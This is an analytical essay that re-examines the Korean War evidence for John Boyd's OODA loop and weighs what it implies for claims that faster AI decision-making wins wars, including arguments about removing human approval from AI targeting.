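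The Vietnam figure is better. American crews fought about 600 engagements there between 1965 and 1973, shooting down some 190 aircraft and losing 75. Reconstructions of these fights showed that around 80% of the crews shot down, on both sides, were unaware of the attack or noticed it too late to defend themselves. Red Baron, an American study from that war described by NDU Press (2020), similarly found that MiG-21s caused many Air Force losses by attacking almost unseen from behind.

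The 80% includes some pilots who did see their attacker. If a pilot notices a MiG two seconds before it fires and needs three seconds to react, a follower of Boyd could fairly say that he lost because his cycle was too slow. But he lost in his first cycle, before his picture of the fight had time to grow steadily more wrong.

Watts thinks the arrival of jets in Korea did not change this pattern, but he gives no Korean percentage, and neither do Robinson, Taylor or CSBA. Some evidence supports his view. Taylor describes how MiGs worked in pairs early in the war. One pair dived past the Americans as a decoy, and when the Americans chased it, a second pair attacked them from behind.

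By the earlier estimates, Sabres shot down between 39 and 220 of the 533 MiGs, or 7% to 41%, by hawking, which meant attacking them as they took off or landed. Many of those MiG pilots could do little even if they saw the Sabre coming, so this range is a rough minimum for the share of MiG losses in which the pilot had little chance to respond. Surprise attacks elsewhere would raise that share by an unknown amount.

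Gun-camera film might provide a better number, because it shows what the MiG was doing when the Sabre opened fire. A researcher could count how many MiGs were flying straight. Without the pilots' testimony, that count would overstate surprise, because late in the war MiG pilots sometimes knew about an attack and chose not to turn.

Some fights were long. Frederick Blesse followed one MiG through a descent of more than 13,000 feet, and in December 1952 a wingman fired all his ammunition at another that kept maneuvering. Such fights are more likely to be retold because they make good stories, which is a reason to doubt that they were typical.

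### Hartmann's coffee break

Robinson's *OODA Loop or Coffee Break* compares Boyd's method with Hartmann's, which centered on avoiding dogfights. Hartmann spotted an enemy, decided whether he could surprise him, attacked from very close range and broke away at once. If the enemy saw him first, he left and took what he called a coffee break until a better chance came. He learned this patience from Edmund Rossmann, an older pilot whose wounded arm kept him from making hard turns.

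Hartmann planned to attack and leave before the enemy pilot could make any decisions, so he was not trying to decide faster than his opponent. His sequence of see, decide, attack and break differs in this way from Boyd's observe, orient, decide and act, though the steps look much alike.

The military theorist Jim Storr, whom Robinson quotes, objects more generally that the OODA loop puts too much weight on repetition and too little on a single decisive act. He writes that "aces scarcely ever dogfight" and that their biographies show almost no sign of repeated moves and countermoves. He argues that they usually succeed in one pass because of exceptional eyesight, marksmanship and situational awareness.

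Storr's evidence covers only aces, and in Korea aces scored 38% of the Sabres' claimed victories. Less able pilots scored the other 62%, and they may have ended up in more turning fights. Hartmann could also usually escape if an attack went wrong because, as his biographer Erik Schmidt notes, most of his Soviet opponents were less skilled than the pilots in the West. Sabre pilots did not always have this advantage.

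Boyd gave similar advice. He said that a pilot who stays with one opponent invites another to attack him, so "you want to spend as little time with a guy as possible". Robinson thinks this contradicts the OODA loop, which takes a long duel to disorient the slower pilot. Boyd could have answered that a fast transient ends the duel quickly, but then the winner needs one sharp maneuver and a good shot, and his opponent's state of mind hardly matters.

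### What surprise does to the ratio

Suppose two forces, equal except that one has a much faster decision cycle, lose 100 aircraft fighting each other. If 80 of the losses are surprises and split evenly, each side loses 40 that way. If the faster side wins 90% of the other 20 fights, it shoots down 18 more aircraft and loses 2 more, for a total of 58 destroyed and 42 lost, a ratio of only about 1.4:1. Even if it won all 20, the ratio would be 1.5:1.

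The 1.4 matches the Sabre's ratio against the elite Soviet divisions only by coincidence, because the 90% is invented. The ceiling is more informative because, under these assumptions, a faster cycle can't produce a ratio near 5.8:1, let alone the 11:1 Boyd quoted. If surprises were split evenly and the Sabres won 90% of the remaining fights, surprises could make up no more than about 12% of losses for the ratio to reach 5.8:1.

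A defender of Boyd could reasonably reply that surprises need not split evenly between the two sides. A pilot with a better view is more likely to see the enemy first, so the canopy may have decided who surprised whom. The next table keeps surprise attacks at 80% of losses but gives the Sabres a growing share of those attacks.

| Share of surprise victories that go to the Sabres | Ratio if Sabres win half of the other fights | Ratio if Sabres win 90% of the other fights |
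|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 4.6 | 9.0 |

Surprise affects the kill ratio much more than dogfighting does here. Sabres that got 80% of the surprises but had no advantage in duels would still achieve 2.8:1, while Sabres that won every duel but got only half the surprises would achieve no more than 1.5:1. The canopy could therefore have mattered a great deal, but by letting the pilot see the enemy first rather than go through his cycle faster.

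Later tests suggest the same. In 1977 American F-15s and F-14s fought hundreds of mock battles in Nevada against smaller F-5Es, which stood in for Soviet fighters. Watts reports that the better aircraft dominated less than expected, except in some conditions such as one-against-one fights. In one of the two test series, the way people interacted affected the outcome five times as much as the numbers on each side or help from ground radar at the start. Boyd's mechanism should work best in one-against-one fights, but pilots in MiG Alley usually fought in groups.

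Watts treats situational awareness and technology as rival explanations, and says that awareness decided at least four times as many fights as technology did. But the two are hard to separate, because some technology improved awareness. The Sabre's canopy did, and so did the radar near Antung, which by December 1950 could track American bombers almost 150 miles away and presumably helped controllers warn the MiG pilots. Height, the position of the sun and an alert wingman also affected who saw whom.

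To reach 5.8:1 overall, the Sabres would have needed about 84% of the surprises, even if they won 90% of the other fights. In the first eight months, when their pilots already had the bubble canopy, their ratio was 1.4:1, and the same calculation puts their share of the surprises between 50% and 60%.

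## Does the tempo theory stand without the Korean ratio?

The tempo theory is still plausible without the 10:1 ratio, but it has little measured support. How much the theory loses depends on whether Boyd's readers treat Korea as evidence for it or as an illustration of it.

### Evidence or illustration?

To show that a faster cycle wins fights by a wide margin, the Korean evidence needs a large exchange ratio that other causes cannot explain. At a ratio of 5.8:1, weaker opponents alone perhaps account for a factor of four, and airfield ambushes and better gunsights could account for all of the remaining factor of about 1.4. Boyd's extension of the idea to armies is weaker too, since Korea was the only one of his three early examples that had an exchange ratio.

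As an illustration, Korea only has to show what Boyd's terms mean. The Sabre's bubble canopy helped its pilot observe and its hydraulic controls helped him act, and both statements would be true even if the Sabres had lost. A lecturer can use the example this way with any kill ratio, or none. He cannot use it to illustrate the slower side's mental collapse without pointing to MiG pilots who collapsed because they could not keep up with their opponents' tempo. The best candidates are the pilots whose aircraft went into spins before anyone fired at them, but faulty aircraft may explain many of those spins.

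*Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025) contains transcripts of Boyd's briefings and an introduction by Osinga, a retired Dutch air commodore who flew the F-16. Osinga admits that Boyd "used (or cherry-picked) history" both to validate patterns he had seen in air combat and to make his presentations credible. Boyd did not keep these two uses apart. An audience that believes a theory because the examples are impressive is treating them as evidence, even if the speaker didn't intend them that way.

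Osinga still includes Korea when he explains where Boyd's ideas came from, but he gives no ratio. He writes that Boyd attributed American success in the air to good training, a better view and quick transitions. Osinga lists training first, although Boyd had set it aside in 1977 as too small a factor.

### Robinson's reversal

In *The Blind Strategist*, Robinson criticized much of Boyd's historical research as flawed and his conclusions as poor, but accepted the Korean example. In the email that changed Robinson's mind about the 10:1 ratio, Hankins also wrote that the true figure was probably "still in the US's favor" and recommended Xiaoming Zhang's history of the Chinese side. Robinson's article grew out of that advice.

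Robinson's new argument reverses Boyd's. If the loop describes air combat, he reasons, the Sabre's canopy and controls should have given its pilots a decisively faster cycle and a lopsided kill ratio. He thinks they got only a slight advantage, so he concludes that the loop is not an adequate model of these fights.

Recorded losses support a ratio of five or six to one, and that conclusion would follow more easily from a ratio close to even. His argument is stronger for the elite Soviet divisions, against which the ratio was only about 1.4:1.

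He also observes that Werrell, Dildy and Thompson, Cleaver and Napier never mention the loop in their detailed histories, and infers that it has little use there. Their silence is weak evidence, because a historian can leave out a theory without having considered it. Still, the people who have studied these fights most closely evidently felt no need for it.

Robinson nevertheless calls the loop valuable, and quotes Hankins as saying that many fighter pilots use it as a tool. A routine that reminds a pilot to look again before he acts may help him fly better, even if faster cycles did not win the air war in Korea. But Robinson does not compare pilots who learned the loop with pilots who did not, so the only evidence he gives for its value is its popularity.

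Hankins criticizes Boyd's method, describing the 1976 briefing as a set of "carefully picked historical examples". He takes the loop to mean that whoever repeatedly completes the cycle faster will always win. On that reading, a single clear case of the slower side winning would refute it. He reports that admirers rank Boyd with Clausewitz and Sun Tzu while critics find the loop simplistic, and he does not choose between them.

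### What Boyd drew in 1995

Boyd's defenders would say that the word "always" belongs to a popular version of the theory. According to Osinga, Boyd never drew the familiar circle of four steps. The only loop he drew appears in "The Essence of Winning and Losing", a briefing of a few slides that he completed in 1995, two years before his death.

In the circle, the time for each lap is the sum of the times for its four steps, and the side with the smaller total is faster.

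Orientation dominates the 1995 diagram. Boyd filled it with what affects how a person interprets what he sees, including genetic heritage, cultural traditions and previous experience. He added analysis and synthesis, or taking ideas apart and combining the pieces in new ways. One line runs from orientation back to observation, because what a person expects affects where he looks. Another runs straight to action, because a practiced response needs no separate decision. Boyd labeled decision a hypothesis and action a test, and drew feedback from both to observation.

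In the earlier example, a Sabre pilot sees a MiG roll left. In the circular version of Boyd's loop, he interprets the roll, then decides, then acts. In the 1995 diagram, a veteran may pull up the moment he recognizes the roll, while he is still watching the MiG and revising his idea of what it will do. A researcher timing him would not know when a cycle began or ended. The veteran may also beat a quicker-thinking novice simply because he recognized the maneuver correctly.

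Brown (2021), in *Opportunity Lost*, reproduces Boyd's handwritten drafts of the diagram. In one, Boyd noted the source of each part. Analysis and synthesis came from his 1976 essay "Destruction and Creation", the contents of orientation from "Organic Design for Command and Control", and hypothesis and test from "Conceptual Spiral". Brown concludes that the loop was the culmination of Boyd's ideas and that Robinson was wrong to treat it as their origin. Brown's argument is persuasive for the diagram, but Boyd was already describing an "observation-decision-action loop" to audiences in 1978.

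Brown also rejects Korea as the source of the loop, based on Boyd's note about the YF-16 and YF-17. In his 2018 book, though, he had written that the contrast between Soviet and American fighters "resonated" with Boyd, who returned to it as he developed his theory. Even if the loop did originate elsewhere, that would not replace the evidence that Korea no longer provides.

Few people learned the theory from the 1995 diagram. Robinson says the final version has had little influence. Richards explains on Slightly East of New that Boyd added the briefing to his collected work late and, as far as Richards knows, never gave out bound copies that included it. Osinga says American defense policy adopted the simple version in 1996, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff looked forward to "OODA-loop dominance" through much quicker decisions.

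### Speed or adaptation?

Osinga argues that Boyd's real subject was adaptation. On this view, an army, like a living thing, survives by revising its picture of a changing world, and it wins by preventing the enemy from doing the same. Boyd said that orientation "shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act". Richards also distinguishes the popular circular version of the OODA loop from what he calls "Boyd's Real OODA Loop" in one of his papers.

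Boyd's slides support part of this defense. In one late version, he advised going through the loop "more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity", so speed was one of several ways to get ahead. He also wrote that the cycle takes longer at higher levels of command, and that small units should work at a fast tempo within a slower and larger pattern. A general who tried to decide as fast as his platoon leaders would be misreading him. The defenders are right that Boyd meant more than speed, but he never gave up speed or the aim of getting inside the enemy's loop.

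If an army's victory is the only evidence that it adapted well, then the claim that the more adaptable side wins cannot be false. To test the claim, an analyst needs evidence of adaptation that appears before the result, such as how long each side takes to change its tactics after it meets a new threat.

Korea has some examples of forces adapting quickly or slowly, and they may suit Boyd's later theory better than the exchange ratio does. The Americans moved their B-29s to night flying within weeks of the losses of October 1951, but they took until 1952 to bring the wingman closer to his leader. The Soviets replaced entire divisions at once, which sent home the men who had learned the most. A historian could compare how quickly each side made such changes without knowing how many aircraft it shot down.

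### France in 1940

Most of Boyd's later examples came from land warfare. His 1977 slides had already included the German defeat of France, labeled "Blitzkrieg vs. Maginot Line Mentality", alongside the Sabre.

Germany attacked on 10 May 1940. One army group advanced into the Netherlands and Belgium, and the best French and British forces moved north to meet it. The main armored force came through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, farther south, and crossed the Meuse River around Sedan on 13 May. A week later its tanks reached the English Channel near Abbeville and cut off the armies in Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

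Boyd explained victories like this one in terms of a *Schwerpunkt*, or main effort, and *Nebenpunkte*, lesser efforts that distract the enemy or tie him down. In 1940 the advance into Belgium distracted the Allies from the main effort at Sedan. German commanders told their subordinates what to achieve and let them choose how, so a unit that found a gap could push through it without waiting for orders. Boyd thought that an enemy facing many such threats at once could not respond in time, and that its army broke into pieces that no longer worked together.

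A rough calculation shows how much a delay could hurt the defenders. The Germans covered the 140 miles or so from Sedan to Abbeville in about seven days, an average of some 20 miles a day. If a French headquarters needed 24 hours to turn a report into an order, the leading tanks would by then have been about 20 miles beyond the position in the report. With a delay of six hours, they would have been only about five miles beyond it.

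In this calculation, the outcome depends on how long the defender takes compared with how fast the situation changes. The Germans' decision time does not appear in it, although slow decisions would certainly have slowed their tanks. This is close to Osinga's idea of adaptation, and an army that took too long could be defeated even if its commanders remained calm.

Robinson objects that Boyd learned about German methods from men who had reasons to embellish their accounts. In Brown's summary, generals such as Guderian, Manstein, Balck and Mellenthin wrote self-serving accounts after the war, and the British writer Basil Liddell Hart tried to claim credit for inventing blitzkrieg. Robinson calls the result "a foundation of deceit". The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Blind Strategist* describes his case as detailed and well supported, but argues that it does not fully discredit Boyd.

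Boyd had a chance to check some of this in 1979 and 1980, when he and his allies questioned Balck and Mellenthin at a series of conferences in the United States. The two generals contradicted many of their questioners' ideas about blitzkrieg, leaving subordinates to choose their methods, and the difference between maneuver and attrition. Robinson says Boyd ignored this testimony and remained in a "fantasy world".

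Brown concedes that the exchanges raise "entirely valid questions" about the theory, but he replies that Robinson never looked properly at what Boyd did next. The only recorded version of "Patterns of Conflict" that Robinson used dates from 1978, before the conferences. Boyd's papers contain 33 sets of slides for that briefing, several from after the conferences, and 44 versions of his other briefings, all dated after 1980.

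Brown's evidence is strongest on Liddell Hart. Around 1986 Boyd told congressional staff that Liddell Hart's book on strategy was "a lot of garbage". In a 1989 talk he named Liddell Hart six times, Sun Tzu 37 times and Clausewitz 46 times. This shows that Boyd did not trust Liddell Hart uncritically by then, but not how much he had relied on him a decade earlier.

Brown's reply is weaker on the generals. Boyd had many opportunities to correct himself in the later versions, but Brown does not identify anything Boyd changed because of what Balck and Mellenthin had said. The slides in Brown and Osinga's book include one on Balck's ideas about command, and Boyd continued to count Guderian, Manstein, Balck and Rommel among the leading practitioners of maneuver. Brown is more convincing when he rejects the charge of deliberate deception, which would require evidence of what Boyd believed.

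The generals' unreliable memoirs also weaken the evidence from France less than inflated kill claims weakened the evidence from Korea. The 10:1 kill ratio was itself wrong, but nobody doubts that France fell in six weeks. The memoirs affect the explanation for the defeat, particularly how freely German officers acted and whether their speed caused the French collapse. French orders and message logs would be better evidence, as the testimony of MiG pilots would be for Korea.

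Even then, speed would not be the only possible explanation for the Germans' success. The Allies had sent their best troops to the wrong place. Boyd himself quotes the historian Cyril Falls in his slides. Falls thought the Germans owed much of their success to dive-bombers, which drove artillerymen from their guns and badly unsettled "French divisions of low categories". Surprise, superior equipment and weak opponents are also the main alternatives to Boyd's explanation of the Sabre's success.

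### Guerrillas and the Gulf War

Guerrilla war seems a poor example of tempo, because guerrillas often win by making a war last. Osinga lists this among the standard objections to Boyd, whose critics say speed matters relatively little in a long insurgency.

Boyd responded by looking for what guerrillas had in common with blitzkrieg. He argued that both infiltrate the enemy's side, turn its members against one another and separate it from its allies. Guerrillas also use darkness, weather and terrain to scatter and regroup. They can be quicker than their opponents in every ambush while their leaders wait years for a political result. This is a sensible way to reconcile guerrilla war with blitzkrieg, but the length of a war cannot be evidence against the theory if a six-week victory and a ten-year victory both support it.

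Boyd studied ways to defeat guerrillas and blitzkrieg as well as their successes. One of his slides, based on German experience, describes how to slow an armored attack with repeated raids before striking its flank. But his examples don't give a success rate. Even if the faster side won exactly half of all campaigns, Boyd could still have filled his slides with fast winners. The German army that overran France later lost in Russia, so speed was at most one part of what it needed to win.

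In the foreword to Brown and Osinga's book, Hammond says there is "valid, science-based evidence" for maneuver warfare, particularly in the Gulf War of 1991. Hankins is much more skeptical of Boyd's contribution to that war. Boyd's admirers credit him with the "left hook", the attack around the Iraqi flank, which he supposedly proposed to Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense. Hankins replies that in every history he has seen, the idea predates their meeting. He accepts that Boyd influenced the Marines, whose attack in the east was mostly a feint. But the American-led coalition controlled the air and had far better equipment, so it is hard to tell from its victory how much faster decisions mattered.

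### What a test would need

Boyd described science as a self-correcting process of observation, hypothesis and test. Osinga notes that critics complain Boyd's work contains no such test of the OODA loop.

A test of the theory would first have to measure cycle time without considering who won, because otherwise researchers could simply assume that the winner's cycle was faster. In a flight simulator, a researcher could measure the time from the start of an opponent's maneuver to the pilot's first suitable response. Instructors would judge whether the response was suitable before learning the result. This measure would also work for Boyd's 1995 diagram, because it doesn't depend on whether the pilot made a separate decision before responding.

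The opponents would also have to be comparable. Pilots could fly identical simulated aircraft, with a half-second delay added to one side's controls, and then switch sides. A second series could delay what the pilot sees instead. If the delay produced a true advantage of 1.4:1, the researcher would need about 280 fights with a clear winner for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from an even contest at the usual 5% significance level.

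Finally, some result would have to count against the theory. Boyd's more distinctive claim is that the slower pilot understands less and less as the fight continues. Finding that delayed pilots lose more often would tell us little about this, because almost anyone would expect it. Suppose 20% of the slower pilot's responses are wrong in the first exchange. If the figure is still 20% in the fifth, the pilot may be losing because he is always late, and Boyd's explanation fails. If it rises to 40%, even when his position is no worse than at the start, the explanation gains real support.

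A simulator cannot reproduce the fear of death, so a negative result would not settle what happens in war. Historians could supplement simulator experiments with dated reports and orders from real campaigns. For France in 1940, they could measure how long each headquarters took to respond to events, then check whether its orders became less appropriate as well as more delayed as the campaign went on.

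The most recent writing on Boyd has other aims. Brown and Osinga's book presents his words and traces the ideas behind them. A 2025 paper by the physician George Cybulski, listed on Slightly East of New, uses Boyd's ideas in case studies of low back pain. In a presentation for the US Army War College, Chun and Whitt (2026) describe the OODA loop as "a learning approach to reducing uncertainty on the battlefield". A researcher could test that description by comparing people who use the loop with people who don't, without knowing how many MiGs the Sabres shot down.

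## What does Korea tell us about the claim that faster AI decisions win wars?

The Korean air war gives little support to the claim that the side with faster AI will win, but does not refute it. People who make this claim today usually argue from the OODA loop or simply from the belief that speed wins, and few cite Korea. Some uses of AI also need speed for reasons unrelated to Boyd.

### From the loop to "hyperwar"

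John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, who ran an AI company, made a well-known early version of the argument in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute (2017). They predicted a "hyperwar" in which human decision making would be "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop. Each cycle would take a fraction of a second, which would give "the decisive edge to the side with the more autonomous decision-action concurrency". By concurrency they meant that machines could make and coordinate many decisions at once, so their argument was about scale as well as speed.

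Allen and Husain illustrated hyperwar with two fictional attacks on American destroyers. In the first, set in 2018, the crew cannot react in time to a swarm of drones, and the captain abandons ship. In the second, set in 2027, an AI defense launches its own swarm and saves the ship, and the captain reflects that the human decisions had nearly lost the ship. The stories show what hyperwar might look like, but they aren't evidence, because Allen and Husain chose who won. Their real examples of sudden change in war were cavalry, the rifled musket and the blitzkrieg.

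In *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, Husain (2021) later tied the idea to Boyd by name. He introduced Boyd through the F-16 and the Gulf War, and concluded that an enemy with a much slower loop would find it impossible "to contend or respond". Part of his evidence was a 2020 contest in which AI programs easily beat human opposition in simulated F-16 dogfights. The contest is good evidence that AI can win a dogfight, but weaker evidence that a faster loop is what wins it, because the score does not separate quick decisions from better aim or steadier flying.

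### American officials and military writers

In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, made speed official policy in his AI strategy for the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. He wrote that "speed wins" and told officials to treat "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but did not define alignment.

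Hegseth doesn't mention Boyd, the loop or Korea. He is mostly concerned with how fast the department adopts AI, and he wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their release. This is only partly Boyd's subject, because an army could update its software every month and still take a day to answer an attack. But one of Hegseth's projects would use AI agents in "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and that part of his argument does concern decisions in combat.

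The Department of the Air Force (2026) relies on the OODA loop more directly. In its AI strategy, the department promises to improve each stage and expects future advantage to depend on "the speed and quality of our decisions". Major General Luke Cropsey also wanted both speed and quality, and thought they would produce "an OODA loop that, quite frankly, nobody can catch up to" (Air & Space Forces Association, *Accelerating Decision Superiority*, transcript). In September 2026, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed much the same stages without mentioning Boyd. He said that advantage will go to the side that can "see first, who can understand first, decide first, and act first" (MeriTalk, *Caine Urges Joint Force to Adapt Now for Contested, Technology-Driven War*).

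Writers at military colleges and contractors are more likely to name Boyd. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) explains that his framework links military advantage to going through the stages "more skillfully and rapidly" than the enemy. *The Evolution of the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), posted on a US Army blog, argues that shorter decision times require new command procedures. *The Boyd Loop Explanation of Artificial Intelligence for Policy Makers* (Yanoschik and Jones, 2024) uses the loop as a teaching tool and calls it one of the most effective frameworks for describing military operations.

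*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of the legal and moral risks of using language models in military decisions, traces the OODA loop to Boyd's attempt to explain air combat in Korea. It then applies the loop to AI systems that advise commanders. It presents Korea as the origin of the idea, not as proof that faster loops win.

| Argument | What it draws on | Where the advantage comes from |
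|---|---|---|
| *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* | Boyd's loop, traced to Korea | Less delay and better awareness |
| Husain | Boyd's loop, the F-16 and the Gulf War | Many fast decisions at once |
| Murray and colleagues | Boyd's loop | Skill and speed |
| Allen and Husain for the U.S. Naval Institute | The loop | More autonomous, simultaneous decisions |
| Department of the Air Force | The loop | Speed and quality |
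| Caine, as quoted by MeriTalk | Neither | Seeing, understanding, deciding and acting first |
| Hegseth for the Department of War | Neither | Fast adoption and short cycles |

Correcting the kill ratio matters because several of these arguments assume that the faster side wins, and the Sabre was the example Boyd and his followers most often used to support that assumption. The correction does not directly refute any of the arguments.

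### The inference, step by step

Put together, the argument from Korea to AI would run like this:

1. In Korea, the side with the faster decision cycle won by a wide margin.
2. So the side with the faster cycle generally wins, in other kinds of war as well.
3. AI makes decision cycles faster.
4. So the side with the faster AI wins.
5. Waiting for a person to approve an action slows the cycle, so human approval is a costly delay.

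This is a reconstruction, and many of the writers above would start at the second step.

The Korean evidence weakens the first step most. The Sabres did win, probably by five or six to one, but weaker opponents, airfield ambushes and better gunsights could explain that margin, and nobody measured either side's decision cycle. The second step loses its best-known support, though someone could still defend it with other evidence.

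*Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* (2021) gives a more careful version of the second step: if all else is equal, "whoever loops through each step faster will win". All else was far from equal in Korea. Even if this version is true, it could tell us little about who would win a war, because the other differences may be much larger than the difference in speed.

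The combat in MiG Alley provides no evidence for or against the third step, because it can't show how fast a computer can sort images. AI can plainly speed up parts of a decision cycle, but how much this shortens the whole cycle depends on how long the other parts take.

Suppose analysts need 40 minutes to find a mobile missile launcher in drone footage, an officer needs 2 minutes to approve a strike, and the missile needs 15 minutes to arrive, for a total of 57 minutes. If AI finds the launcher in 1 minute, the total falls to 18. Removing the officer's approval as well lowers it to 16, so most of the time saved comes from the faster search. Skipping approval would change the outcome if the launcher drove away after 17 minutes, but not if it stayed for an hour.

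The Cipher Brief's opinion article *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* makes the strongest case that requiring human approval handicaps a military. It argues that the decision cycle runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision, while an enemy who removes the person can go orders of magnitude faster. Human review can then be "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage". Air University's *Effects of AI Enhanced Decision Making on Air Force Doctrine* also counts the removal of "man-in-the-loop delays" as a benefit, though it warns about badly trained AI.

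The fifth step is correct that approval takes time, but the value of a review also depends on the mistakes it prevents. Suppose AI proposes 100 strikes, 95 on real targets and 5 on wrong ones. An officer's review stops four of the five mistakes, but the delay lets ten real targets escape. The review is worthwhile if the harm from one mistaken strike is greater than the benefit of two and a half correct ones.

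If the AI makes only one mistake in 100 and the officer catches it, the threshold rises to about ten good strikes. Better AI weakens the case for review, at least when the only reason for review is to catch errors. The officer may also know of a reason to hold back a correct strike, such as a ceasefire due in an hour. The Korean records contain no figures for any of this.

### Who counts the victories?

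American pilots in Korea counted their kills more accurately than their opponents did, but they still claimed roughly 1.25 to 1.5 times as many MiGs as they shot down. Anyone who wants to show that AI wins battles should therefore treat a victor's own count as only a starting point.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said under oath that AI had helped the US military attack 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours during the recent fighting against Iran, or about 21 an hour. Task & Purpose confirmed that the statement was authentic.

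The number may well be right, because an air force knows what it has fired much better than what it has hit. But it is a count of targets attacked, not destroyed, and it does not show how many the Americans would have struck without AI. It also comes from the official in charge of the department's AI. Former commanders who spoke to Task & Purpose thought AI had mattered more in speeding up the analysis of when and where to strike than in the kill chain itself.

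Historians of the Korean War had to wait about forty years for the other side's records. Satellite images might allow an earlier check on the strikes in Iran, but they would not show which targets mattered to the Iranians.

### Weak opponents and strong ones

The Sabres shot down about nine MiGs for each Sabre lost against most units, but only 1.4 against the elite Soviet divisions. A commander who planned to destroy 200 of the elite divisions' MiGs using the first ratio would have expected to lose about 22 Sabres, but at the actual ratio would have lost about 143.

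American forces face a similar problem with their recent experience. Caine said in the same September speech that the past 25 years had centered on counterinsurgency, in which the United States had decisive advantages in airpower, logistics and control of the electromagnetic spectrum. He warned that the country can no longer assume it will have those advantages. But Hegseth's strategy lists "combat-proven operational data from two decades" of operations among America's main advantages in AI.

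They could both be right. Images of trucks are useful for finding any army's trucks. But data on how an enemy reacts to an attack will be less useful against a stronger opponent if most of it comes from enemies who had no air force and could do little jamming. Results from such wars are also a poor guide to how much faster decisions would help against that opponent.

Supporters of the claim that faster decisions win wars could cite the F-15, which is a better example than the Sabre. Robinson cites a figure of 104 air victories for the F-15, with no losses in air combat. That is far more lopsided than Korea, and a record of no losses is harder to inflate than a record of victories. But the F-15 also had powerful radar and long-range missiles, and many of its opponents were poorly trained. As with the Sabre, these other advantages make it hard to tell how much decision speed contributed.

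A strong opponent will also have AI. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) predicts that each side's combination of people and machines will try to "turn inside" the other's loop. Suppose one side's drone decides in 0.1 seconds and the other's in 0.2, but both need three seconds to change direction. The first drone decides twice as fast, but its whole cycle is only 3% shorter, at 3.1 seconds instead of 3.2.

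### Seeing first

A faster decision cycle does not help a pilot who never sees the attack, and about 80% of the airmen shot down in Vietnam noticed the attack on them too late or not at all.

Allen and Husain's stories fit this better than they may have intended. A cyberattack has already disabled their first destroyer's sensors, so it does not detect the swarm. On the second ship, AI stops the cyberattack, so the sensors keep working and the crew gets a warning. The second ship also responds faster, but the first would have been in serious trouble however quickly its crew decided.

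Modern air combat has moved further in this direction. Robinson writes that radar and airborne warning aircraft let pilots find their enemies at much greater distances, and he expects a growing share of victories to come from missiles fired beyond visual range. Ideally, an F-35 pilot would shoot down an opponent who is unaware of him.

This counts against the tempo theory rather than against AI. A program that searches thousands of images may find the enemy first even if an officer then spends several minutes deciding what to do. But that advantage also makes the program a target. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* warns that an enemy who attacks observation or orientation can cause catastrophic decisions, and that people tend to defer to authorities, whether human or machine. If a false picture fools both the program and the officer, a faster cycle only leads them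 to make the mistake sooner.

### Did it achieve the mission?

At Namsi in October 1951 the Sabres had the better exchange ratio, but bomber losses forced the Americans to stop daytime B-29 raids. Similarly, we cannot tell from the 2,000 targets in Iran whether the United States got what it wanted from the campaign. Boyd might have agreed. Robinson quotes him complaining that American commanders in Vietnam "were thinking body count, attrition."

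Hegseth's strategy shows how hard this is to avoid. He ordered monthly reports on deployment speed and operational cycle time, and asked for measures of "mission impact". Officials can time the first two, but they have to agree on what counts as impact. If they can't, they may end up managing by the speed measures alone. By Cleaver's account, commanders in Korea did something similar when they made MiG victories their measure of success.

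Sometimes the mission is to prevent a war. White (2026), of the US Army War College, compares automated military systems with the trading programs behind the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which reacted to one another and erased roughly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. White fears that a false alarm could set off the same kind of chain reaction between two nuclear-armed states before their leaders knew there was a crisis. He doesn't estimate how likely this is. But if it happened, the side that fired first would have failed in its main mission of preventing war, even if it destroyed more targets.

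### Better decisions as well as faster ones

The best reply is that AI can improve the quality of decisions as well as their speed. The Air Force strategy predicts that AI will make observations more accurate and help commanders make sense of them. Both should remain valuable even if Boyd was wrong about tempo.

*From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes how British controllers in the Second World War used a simple rule, the "Tizzy angle", to work out the course a fighter should fly to meet a German bomber. When they knew the bomber's altitude, the rule raised the interception rate to about 90% and saved several minutes. The controllers' decisions became better and faster at the same time, so we cannot tell from the interception rate how much each improvement contributed.

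Grossman and Goldman think militaries racing to deploy AI are in "the wrong race". They would rather militaries compete to collect better data, build better models and use them well in operations. Speed is only one of the advantages they recommend looking for. An army might instead use a new kind of data or make its existing models more accurate.

This reply is convincing, but it changes the conclusion. If AI helps mainly by improving commanders' understanding, the side that understands more should win, which may not be the side with the faster AI. Human approval also looks less like a pure delay, because a reviewer who notices that the picture of the situation is wrong improves their side's orientation.

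That benefit could disappear if the reviewer depends on the same system. The National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS) expects orientation to become "increasingly machine-mediated". An officer who sees the battlefield only through an AI's summary has little basis for disagreeing with its recommendation. The Cipher Brief questions whether the people supposedly in the loop are "actually doing anything". If they are not, their approval might only add a few seconds of delay, which would be a reason to give them independent information or to stop counting on them as a safeguard.

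### Missiles and software flaws

Whatever the Korean evidence shows, defense against incoming missiles requires decisions at machine speed. A missile flying at twice the speed of sound just above the sea covers 17 miles in about 40 seconds. If a ship's radar first detects the missile 17 miles away, and an interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach it at a safe distance from the ship, the crew has 25 seconds to decide. If ten missiles arrived together, an officer who approved each shot separately would have 2.5 seconds for each.

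White names three systems that already fire automatically in such cases: Aegis and Phalanx, which protect ships, and Iron Dome, which protects Israel from rockets. People still decide beforehand the conditions under which each system may fire. A commander can demand near certainty during a tense standoff and accept less once an attack has begun.

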